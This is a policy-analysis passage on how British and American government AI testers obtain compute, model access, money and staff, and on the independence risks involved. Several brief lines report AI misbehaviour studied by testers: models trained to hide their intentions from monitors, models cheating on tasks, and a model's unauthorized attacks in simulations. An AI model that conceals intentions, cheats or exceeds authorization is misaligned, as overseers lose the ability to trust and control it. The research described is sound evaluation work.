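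Memory is often the main obstacle. Britain's most powerful public AI machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the OECD, and each has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which is the memory of 21 chips. Retraining every weight needs roughly eight times as much memory, because the software keeps several extra numbers for each one. That would take about 167 chips, or 28,000 chip-hours a week. Testers can avoid most of this by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, although the result may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

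Safety research can use even more computing power. To test whether monitors catch models that hide their intentions, researchers may train several such models and try several monitors on each. AISI uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*.

### What an evaluation costs

The bill for testing over a company's interface is the product of four numbers:

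cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Companies charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If a model reads nine tokens for each one it writes, the average price is $7 per million. Prices differ between models and change often, but the totals below rise or fall in proportion to the average price.

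The first row of the table is based on AISI's July study of open models. The second is based on its rerun with 20 times as many tokens, and assumes that the rerun also made five attempts per task. The third repeats that larger test with five different sets of prompts and tools, as a team doing serious elicitation might. The last column assumes 15 new models a year, which is how many three companies would release at OpenAI's recent pace.

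| Evaluation | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost per model | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70 | 5 | 2.5 million | $6,125 | $92,000 |
| Long | 96 | 5 | 50 million | $168,000 | $2.5 million |
| Long, with elicitation | 96 | 25 | 50 million | $840,000 | $12.6 million |

These are upper limits, since a model that solves a task early stops using tokens. Any government could afford the short test. The long test with elicitation, which covers only hacking, would exceed CAISI's entire $10 million budget and use about a sixth of AISI's.

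Long agent tasks raise the bill faster than their length suggests. An agent works in steps, such as running a command and looking at the output, and at each step it normally rereads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, then over *n* steps the model reads about:

tokens read = k × n² / 2

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, half of which the model writes. At Opus 4.5 prices, a 50-step task costs about $7 and a 500-step task costs about $630, which is more than 90 times as much for ten times as many steps. Developers reduce the cost by charging about a tenth of the usual price for text the model has just read, which brings the totals down to roughly $1.50 and $70. Agents can also shorten their own records as they go, though a poor summary may leave out a detail the model needs later. Even with either remedy, a test that keeps up with models' growing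 time horizons will tend to cost more each year.

### Who owns the machines and who holds the model

A tester can get compute in several ways, and they differ most in what the company can see and switch off.

| Arrangement | Owner of the machines | Holder of the weights | Who can see the results | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's interface | Company or its cloud supplier | Company | Tester and company | Tester |
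| Donated credits | Company or its cloud supplier | Company | Tester and company | Company |
| Secure environment run by the company | Company | Company | Tester, and company unless it limits its own logs | Depends on the agreement |
| Company's weights on government machines | Government | Company and government | Government | Government, at least for the machines |
| Open-weight model on a public supercomputer | Government or a university | Anyone | Tester | Taxpayers |
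| Joint research | Either side | Usually the company | Both sides | Each side pays its own costs |

As a compromise, the company can keep a version of the model without safeguards in a secure environment, a closed system that approved testers log in to. This protects the weights well, but the company controls the logs, the software and the hours of access. The leaked parts of the White House framework describe a similar high-security setting but don't make clear who would run it.

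The NSA's hacking benchmarks are classified, so the agency presumably cannot send the questions to a company's ordinary servers. It needs either a company system cleared for classified work or a copy of the model on a government machine.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has such a copy. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would deploy the model with Microsoft, and Los Alamos researchers would share it with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

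On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network. An OpenAI representative had delivered the model's weights by hand that May, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Venado has 2,560 GH200 chips, a little under half as many as Isambard-AI. Its users study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other subjects. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model can now access some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

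This is as good as a government can expect for privacy and control. OpenAI cannot read the laboratory's questions or switch the model off remotely. But that control comes with delay. It took seven months from the agreement to get a model working on the classified network, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Advancing the next era of national science* mentions only "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, without naming a newer version.

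Los Alamos is also more of a customer than a tester. It and OpenAI have written evaluations of how scientists could safely use AI in a biology laboratory, but their public descriptions of the Venado deal do not mention a right to retrain the model or publish tests of it. A testing body that wanted a similar deal would have to ask for both rights.

In July, NNSA, the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, announced plans for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than Venado's. More chips would make it easier to install new models but would not shorten the negotiations or the security checks.

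### Britain's public supercomputers

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pays for. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits the government to giving AISI a dedicated track on these machines for evaluations, red-teaming and risk analysis. AISI decides how to use its share, so it does not have to compete with university scientists for each run.

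DSIT did not say how big that share would be, and AISI could do far more with 20% than with 1%. Running every chip in Isambard-AI all year would give about 47.7 million chip-hours, so each 1% is about 477,000 chip-hours, enough for 17 of the week-long retraining runs described above. Renting that much elsewhere would cost about $1.2 million, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

Many others want the same chips. *AIRR compute opportunity*, from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, but no cash. The largest award would use about 3% of the machine for a year. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Ten awards of that size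 would use a fifth of the machine for a year. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 hours on Isambard-AI and a second machine, Zenith, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

DSIT plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The plan combines purpose-built machines with rented cloud capacity, which should help when a testing team needs many chips one week and few the next.

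A public supercomputer's main limit is that it cannot run a closed model unless the company hands over the weights. Isambard-AI is very useful for safety research and for testing models such as Kimi K3, but it doesn't help AISI test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The National AI Research Resource

The American equivalent is mainly a matching service. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, connects researchers with computers, data and models that agencies and companies provide. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and over 800 research projects.

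The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), but the foundation is now making it permanent. In September it set up an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a single website for users and coordinate the suppliers. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award for the center at $35 million over five years and reports that about 900 research teams and educators have been served so far. At $7 million a year, the award is enough to run a service but far too little to buy a large machine, so researchers will still depend on what other agencies and companies contribute.

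The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June for a bill that would write the resource into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, worried that rising costs might leave advanced research "behind closed doors" at large companies.

So far the resource has mostly served universities, and CAISSI has no published share of it comparable to AISI's track in Britain. The resource can still help government testing indirectly, because academics use it to develop methods that testers later adopt.

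### Donated credits and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs a much larger partnership, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, using AI, the department's 17 national laboratories and their data. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative in April 2026. By July, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) described it as a $5 billion effort, though the two figures may count different things.

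A month after the mission's launch, the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations. By the following July, 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations had joined, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) valued their commitments at more than $800 million. That total includes cash, cloud credits, access to models and staff time. A credit valued at list price probably costs the company much less to provide, so the total is a poor measure of how much new money the mission has.

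OpenAI has published its own terms, which are unusually specific:

- $4 million of access to Codex, its programming agent, for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each
- $3 million of model use for two large scientific projects
- up to $10 million of model use for researchers who pay $2.5 million
- early access to some models and features for trusted laboratory leaders
- wider access to advanced hacking abilities for selected laboratory security researchers

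The third offer is a 75% discount, which would cut the cost of the $168,000 long evaluation above to $42,000. A program that planned its work around the discount would pay four times as much for the same work when the offer ended, and OpenAI's announcement gives no end date or promise of renewal.

The U.S. Department of Energy and its laboratories lead 87 of the Genesis Mission's projects, and researchers on the funded projects get commercial models and time on government supercomputers, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. After a year, though, the department was still building the platform that will connect them all.

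Genesis exists to do science, but it also involves some evaluation. One of the two projects that OpenAI is supporting will map where AI can already contribute to scientific discovery, partly to inform governments. The study could be valuable, but OpenAI is supplying the model and the compute for it, and OpenAI's business depends on how useful such models are.

### AISI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, is both a research partner of AISI and one of the companies whose models it tests. Two agreements from December 2025 set out the relationship. One of them, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), covers the wider government. It lasts 36 months, so it should run until about the end of 2028. It gives AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models and provides for joint research, but it is voluntary,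 has no legal force and commits neither side to spend anything.

The other agreement covers joint research by AISI and the company. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) promise shared access to Google DeepMind's models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. The planned subjects are ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects, and its economic effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the same exchange.

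When asked in an interview whether the partnership might affect AISI's objectivity, William Isaac, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). He said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and concerned future questions, not current models. He also said that no money would change hands, that both sides would contribute people and resources, and that the researchers would publish their results.

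Those limits are real, and the chosen subjects suit joint work. AISI would struggle to study how a model's reasoning changes during training without help from someone who trains such models. But access to models and the time of expert colleagues are very valuable to a research institute, even if no money is exchanged.

### Why testers accept the help

No evaluation budget is large enough to buy compute on the scale that commercial AI companies use. DSIT noted in its roadmap that the largest cloud companies had committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025. Britain's public compute program will get up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) between 2025 and 2030, less than a hundredth of what those companies committed in one year.

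Public capacity is also growing more slowly than demand at the frontier. DSIT's planned 20-fold expansion amounts to one doubling every 14 months. In the same document, DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, which over five years is a doubling about every four and a half months. If the expansion happens and the forecast is right, Britain's public capacity will shrink 500-fold relative to what frontier developers use, even though its budget is generous by government standards.

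This argument is strong for research that involves training large models, but weaker for testing finished ones. A government could run all the evaluations in the cost table, even with elicitation, for less than many ordinary IT projects cost. But it cannot buy access to an unreleased model whose owner won't share it. Testers therefore need the companies mostly for access and expertise, and could pay for their own tokens if their budgets allowed. AISI can probably afford this for most tests, but CAISSI, with an eighth of the money, has much less choice.

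Testers who pay for tokens may run fewer attempts or cut them short to save money, and so miss a dangerous ability that shows up only on long runs. Free tokens from the company can make a test more thorough, as long as the company does not decide which tests it will pay for.

### How a supplier could use its position

The simplest risk is that the company withdraws. It can immediately close an account that uses its models through its interface, and it can stop donating credits when a budget runs out or relations worsen. AISI's 17-day exclusion in the autumn showed that even companies on good terms with a tester can withhold their models. A program can also become dependent without noticing. One Los Alamos official told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the model on Venado. OpenAI cannot turn off the model already installed there, but it can decline to supply a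 newer one.

A company can also watch the government's tests of its model. Logs of the prompts sent over its interface could show which dangers the government is worried about, which methods it uses and which tasks the model failed. Engineers who read the logs for ordinary reasons, such as fixing errors, might train the next model on similar problems without intending to cheat. That model's test score would then rise by more than its general ability.

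Influence over the tester is harder to see. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill might test that company's models more gently, or choose subjects the company finds comfortable. AISI's record offers some reassurance. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations, even though it depended on OpenAI for early access and the report could have displeased the company.

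There is less evidence about Google. The five models in AISI's July study of cheating all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This could have many ordinary explanations, including which models were strongest at hacking, and a single study can't show whether there was favoritism. AISI could make its choices clearer by publishing a rule in advance for which models it will test.

The British government wants much more from Google than compute. Under the agreement with DSIT, Google will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and try to develop another for schools. Google had also announced a £5 billion investment in Britain earlier in 2025. DSIT is in charge of attracting such deals and is also AISI's parent department, so an AISI report that embarrassed Google would be awkward for DSIT even if AISI had never accepted free compute.

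### Protections and what the agreements contain

The most useful protection against a supplier withdrawing compute is a fixed allocation, meaning a stated amount for a stated period that the supplier cannot reduce because it dislikes a result. Testers also need their questions and methods kept confidential, and the right to publish without the company's consent. The company could have a short period before publication to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

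None of the published terms contains all three.

| Arrangement | Fixed allocation | Confidential tests | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's track on public machines | Guaranteed, but with no stated amount | AISI controls its own work | No company approval needed for tests of open models |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | Government owns the machine | No published clause, but the network is classified | No published clause |
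| OpenAI's Genesis offer | Spending limits, but no stated duration | No published clause | No published clause |
| DSIT and Google DeepMind | None | None | None |

The companion agreement between AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, which is weaker than a right to publish because a joint paper normally needs both sides' approval. DSIT's agreement also has a conflict-of-interest clause under which cooperation should neither help nor harm Google when it bids for future contracts, but there is no equivalent clause for testing. Such a clause would be only a moral commitment, since the agreement has no legal force, but AISI's staff could cite it in an argument.

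Some recent chips could help with confidentiality because they can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, the company could load its model there and the tester could load the questions, without either seeing what the other had loaded. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker and check the software carefully. A long hacking test with many tools would also be harder to seal than a list of questions.

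A cheaper step would be for testers to disclose what they receive. Medical journals require authors to report who paid for a study and who supplied the drug. AISI and CAISI could likewise state in every evaluation who provided the compute, what it would have cost at list price, and whether the company saw the tests or the draft report.

### A testbed at the national laboratories

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts have circulated a discussion draft of a broad AI bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would give testers a way to use government computers instead of company ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, Section 401 would require the Energy Department and NIST to set up a testbed program with the NSF. The program would bring together the national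 laboratories, NIST, the National AI Research Resource and outside organizations to test AI systems. They would develop repeatable automated tests, prioritize security weaknesses and hold hackathons.

The national laboratories already have large computers, classified networks and specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, which a small office like CAISSI could not assemble on its own. At least one company has also trusted Los Alamos with its model weights. The bill would have CAISSI and the laboratories work together, although the summary of its testbed sections does not mention requiring companies to supply a model.

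CAISSI could have trouble paying for the laboratories' computing power. Under Section 402, the laboratories would provide their resources "on a reimbursable basis" unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the charge. Using 1,000 chips for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill would be $1.8 million, or 18% of CAISSI's current budget.

Charging discourages people from wasting time on expensive machines and protects laboratories whose budgets Congress approved for other work. But CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, so the official who can waive the charge would often be waiving their own department's bill at the Energy Department's expense. The laboratories might respond by putting unpaid testing at the back of the queue. A yearly allocation of chip-hours for testing, with its own funding, would avoid that dispute and let CAISSI start work on the day a model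 arrived.

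## Money, staff and independence

In the earlier example, a new test took 25 months, 16 of which went to funding and hiring. AISI has shortened both with a multi-year budget and permission to recruit outside the normal civil service rules. CAISI has a much smaller budget, which Congress sets one year at a time, and it lost two directors in about three months in 2026.

### Budgets and headcounts

AISI had £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £60 million a year for the following four years, to 2029–30, which it described as enough to maintain the institute's current operations. If inflation runs at 2.5%, the last £60 million will buy about 7% less than the first. The figures are also only plans, because DSIT kept the freedom to move money between programs. Still, a planned four-year budget lets managers hire people for longer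 and start projects that will not finish within the year.

In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI an additional £120 million, equal to two years of its planned budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms worth more than £700 million, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years AISI's share has to cover. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year, including its planned budget.

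Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million, which fits the Associated Press estimate that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2025–26 | £66 million ($89 million) | up to $10 million |
| Latest yearly budget | £60 million ($80 million), before any of the extra £120 million | $10 million |
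| Staff | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about 40 at most, estimated from its budget |
| Top pay | £240,000 ($322,000) for the chief research officer | main federal scale ends just under $200,000 |
| Leader in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete, with a chief research officer as equal co-leader | Arvind Raman, acting, who also runs NIST |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |

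AISI's headcount comes from *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute. The estimate for CAISSI assumes each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, so 40 people would use the whole $10 million and leave nothing for compute. The center could have more than 40 staff if other agencies lend it employees.

Even AISI's budget is small compared with what AI companies can supply. The Treasury's package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At face value, the full £200 million in credits would be worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget and about 27 years of CAISI's.

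For part of 2025, it was also uncertain whether the American institute would keep its staff. That February, Fortune (2025) covered reports of planned layoffs at NIST that would reach the institute. Jason Green-Lowe, then head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said that the savings "would be trivial" and the harm to national security immense. Such reports do some damage whether or not the cuts follow, because the staff with the best offers elsewhere are usually the first to leave.

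### How AISI hired quickly

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. That normally means advertising the post, sifting applications against published criteria and interviewing a shortlist. The independent Civil Service Commission, which enforces the requirement, can make exceptions. Stuart (2024), who chairs the commission, told heads of department in a letter that initial approval for an exception lasts up to two years.

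AISI asked the commission for help in 2024. It was competing for people whose other employers normally took a week to get from an application to a first day at work. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what they worked out:

1. DSIT made a business case that AISI had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.
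2. The commission gave a "Class Approval", which covered a type of job instead of a named person.
3. AISI could then fill a small number of those jobs without an open competition, provided it kept to set conditions, including several technical and behavioral interviews.
4. AISI reported regularly on how it was using the approval, and the commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make.

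The time saving comes mainly from the second step. Under an ordinary exception, a manager has to ask permission for each person, and a candidate with a company offer that expires in a week will not wait for the answer. With a Class Approval, the regulator checks the method once and then monitors how the department uses it. The commission has since extended the approach to other organizations.

The obvious danger is that managers who do not have to advertise jobs can hire their friends. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for directors and more senior staff, but most researchers are below that level, so outsiders have to rely on the commission's monitoring. Short terms are also a problem, because a researcher who joins for two years may be looking for the next job after 18 months, about when they have become most useful.

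Higher pay helped too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000, more than the prime minister earns. The director, formally the chief research officer's equal, would get £100,000 to £162,500. AISI advertised a strategy post at £54,415. It has evidently concentrated its money on technical skills, which AI companies bid for, and pays its other staff roughly like ordinary civil servants. That seems sensible, though it might cause some resentment in an office where both groups work on the same projects.

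Even the top salary is well below what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier company, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people anyway. Part of the attraction is that AISI's staff can examine models from several competing companies before release, which no single company's employees can do. AISI also advertises its senior people, such as its technology chief, Jade Leung, who used to lead a team at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning pioneer on its advisory board. Good researchers tend to join other good researchers, so the first few hires probably made later recruiting much easier.

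The institute can also recruit from a wider pool than most of government. AISI says its technical jobs are open to almost all nationalities and not every job needs security vetting. CAISI would find this hard to copy, because American agencies can rarely pay foreign citizens and much of CAISI's work concerns national security.

AISI grew rapidly as a result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of AISI's strategists, describes AISI growing from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years. By spring 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. The exceptions alone cannot explain this, since AISI also had money and strong support from two governments. But without the exceptions, AISI would have hired the same people much later, if at all.

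### The US Tech Force

The United States has tried to bring technologists into government on a larger scale. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. Advertised salaries were roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

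Those salaries are high for people at that stage of their careers, so pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The program is more likely to be slow because it recruits centrally for many separate agencies. Each agency needs a vacancy, money for the salary and a manager who wants the recruit, and it may also need to get the person a security clearance. AISI recruits for itself, and its interviewers will work with the candidate, know what they can pay and already have the regulator's permission. A CAISSI with the same powers would probably gain more from 20 specialists it chose itself than from a share of 1,000 generalists.

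### Borrowed staff

A government can avoid slow hiring by borrowing people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and state governments for up to two years, and can extend the loan for two more. The home employer can keep paying the salary while the agency reimburses some or all of it, so a professor can join without taking a pay cut. The act does not cover loans from commercial companies. Fellowships work similarly, except that a foundation often pays the fellow.

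Short terms suit building tests better than maintaining them. Suppose a fellow comes for a year, waits two months for computer accounts and security approval, and needs two more to learn how the office works. The remaining eight months are enough to build one test like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months, but not to see how it holds up against several generations of models. A visiting virologist could be very useful for writing questions in that time, but a permanent employee has to maintain them afterward.

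Borrowed staff also bring conflicts of interest, most obviously financial ones. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. A tester who owns shares in OpenAI therefore cannot normally evaluate its models. Selling the shares removes that conflict, but the tester may still feel loyal to former colleagues or hope for a job afterward. The hope of a job may be the hardest to control, because a fellow with ten months left has good reason to think about future employers.

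The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means keeping a person off work that involves a particular company. Recusal works well when there are many companies, but frontier AI has few. A tester who is recused from one of three main developers misses about a third of the work, often the part they know best. A small office can run out of people who are qualified and free of conflicts.

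Section 432 of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan, covers contractors, consultants and temporary fellows who do AI-related work for an agency. Before any of them starts, that person and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the person will not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only public officials should make, such as setting policy. A fellow could presumably run a hacking test on a new model but could not decide that the model was a covered frontier model.

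That line is sound in principle, but whoever designs a test and interprets the results has a great deal of influence over the decision, especially if the official who signs it has no technical training. An agency whose only technical staff are fellows would formally comply with Section 432 but still depend on them for its judgment.

Hiring full-time employees from industry raises the same worries. Several of AISI's leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but AISI still published its unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra in September. An institute that refused to hire anyone from the companies would have few people who know how frontier models are made. It could easily disclose who worked on each evaluation and where those people worked before.

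### Why the American funding bills are not yet money

Congress funds a program in two stages. An authorization creates the program and permits spending up to a set amount. An appropriation, passed in a separate act and normally for one year, provides the money. Authorizing committees can approve large sums without taking money from other programs. Separate appropriations committees have to divide a limited total, and may provide all, part or none of the authorized amount.

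Congress can appropriate far less money than it authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

Only one of the sums discussed for CAISSI is an appropriation.

| Measure | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | 2026 | Money provided |
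| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | 2027–2032 | Committee approved it in June; authorization only |
| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100 million | 2027–2032 | Withdrawn |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | $100 million, plus fees | 2027–2029 | Discussion draft; authorization only |

The House Science Committee approved its bill unanimously, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the work the center would have to do, according to Roll Call. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

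A rough calculation supports Obernolte. Running the long hacking test with elicitation on 15 models a year would cost about $12.6 million. A center with $20 million would have $7.4 million left, enough for about 30 people at $250,000 each. They would also have to cover biology and chemistry, write standards and deal with Congress. The center could run shorter tests, but those are the most likely to understate what a model can do.

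Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center can hire. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let the center pay such experts above the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. For an office of this size, being able to pay more might matter as much as the first $10 million of new money. AISI's chief research officer earns more than 50% above the top of the General Schedule, and AISI still pays less than the companies do.

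The draft would also let CAISSI charge fees to large frontier developers and to the private auditors it would license. Fee revenue depends less on annual appropriations and can grow with the number of models. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, which helped it hire more reviewers and decide faster. Critics of that system say it made the agency too eager to please the companies that pay. CAISSI would have only a handful of payers, so it could face a budget shortfall if a single company refused to pay or left.

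Even a law signed this year might change little at first. If Congress has not finished its appropriations when the fiscal year starts on October 1, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's amounts and blocks most new programs. Fiscal 2027 began this October, and in November the Associated Press still reported the center's allocation as $10 million.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

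Congress once had its own technical experts but lost them when it stopped funding their office. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific questions to its members. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, half of them senators, oversaw the office. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, and it published some 750 reports in all. A 1994 report covered privacy and information security on computer networks, at a time when few members of Congress had used the internet.

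Republicans won both chambers that November and promised to cut the government, starting with Congress itself. They gave the office only enough money to close, which it did in September 1995. Its opponents had some reasonable complaints. A full study often took more than a year, which could be too late for the vote it was meant to inform, and universities and other agencies did similar work. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, particularly after it questioned whether President Reagan's missile defense program could work.

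Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has no staff because Congress stopped funding it. Several attempts to revive it failed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gradually took up technology assessment and set up a larger science team in 2019, replacing part of the office's work 24 years after Congress cut it.

The closure saved very little by federal standards, and the loss would have been hard to see at the time. The published reports survived, but the staff who could answer questions from members of Congress the same afternoon went elsewhere. A testing center is even more vulnerable to this loss, because its reports go out of date within months. The closure also suggests that putting CAISSI into law, as the House bill would, offers limited protection. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the center quietly,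 but Congress could still decline to fund it.

### CAISSI's directors leave

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center. He was still completing his entry paperwork when the department picked someone else. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to move in another direction. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the center hired a director and fired him within days.

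His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. MeriTalk counted him as the second director to resign in that time. According to ExecutiveGov, a Commerce official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Axios reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it had not done so more than three months later.

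AISI's leadership also changed. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont joined in 2025 from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, after the founding director was promoted. In August 2026 AISI named Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser who had helped to set it up, as permanent director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Three directors in under three years is a lot, but each departing director handed over to a successor, and the research leadership stayed in charge of the science. CAISSI's director works part-time and also runs a national laboratory.

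While the post is vacant, an acting director can negotiate access with companies, defend the budget and decide which findings to publish, but has less reason to start projects that take years. The treatment of Burns may also discourage other candidates from the companies, who would have to give up a much larger income for a job they could lose within a week.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department source told The Information that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. In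 November, sources told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. In the meantime, the center had stopped publishing its reports.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. That reason has some merit, because the center has a role in the voluntary framework for testing models before release. Those reviews last at most 30 days, so spending a week passing a memo through two departments would be a serious loss. Some people told the Associated Press that the connection could also bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

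Critics worry that political officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The White House has largely trusted AI companies to police themselves, so a report of a serious failure would embarrass the White House as well as the company. In September, Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. If it managed CAISSI too, the same few officials would influence who could test a model, what the American testers concluded and whether anyone else learned of their findings.

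The missing reports are the critics' best evidence, but they could have other explanations. An office without a permanent director may struggle to approve publications, and some findings about hacking may be too dangerous to release. The administration could settle much of the question by publishing summaries without the sensitive details, or at least a list of the models the center has tested. Even OpenAI, whose models the center evaluates, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

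Britain has made a similar move, with different results so far. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, which supports him and coordinates the rest of the government. Jade Leung was already both AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet testers can evidently keep publishing while working close to political power. Since the move, AISI's publications have included an account of its own mistakes in August and the Zero Energy results in December.

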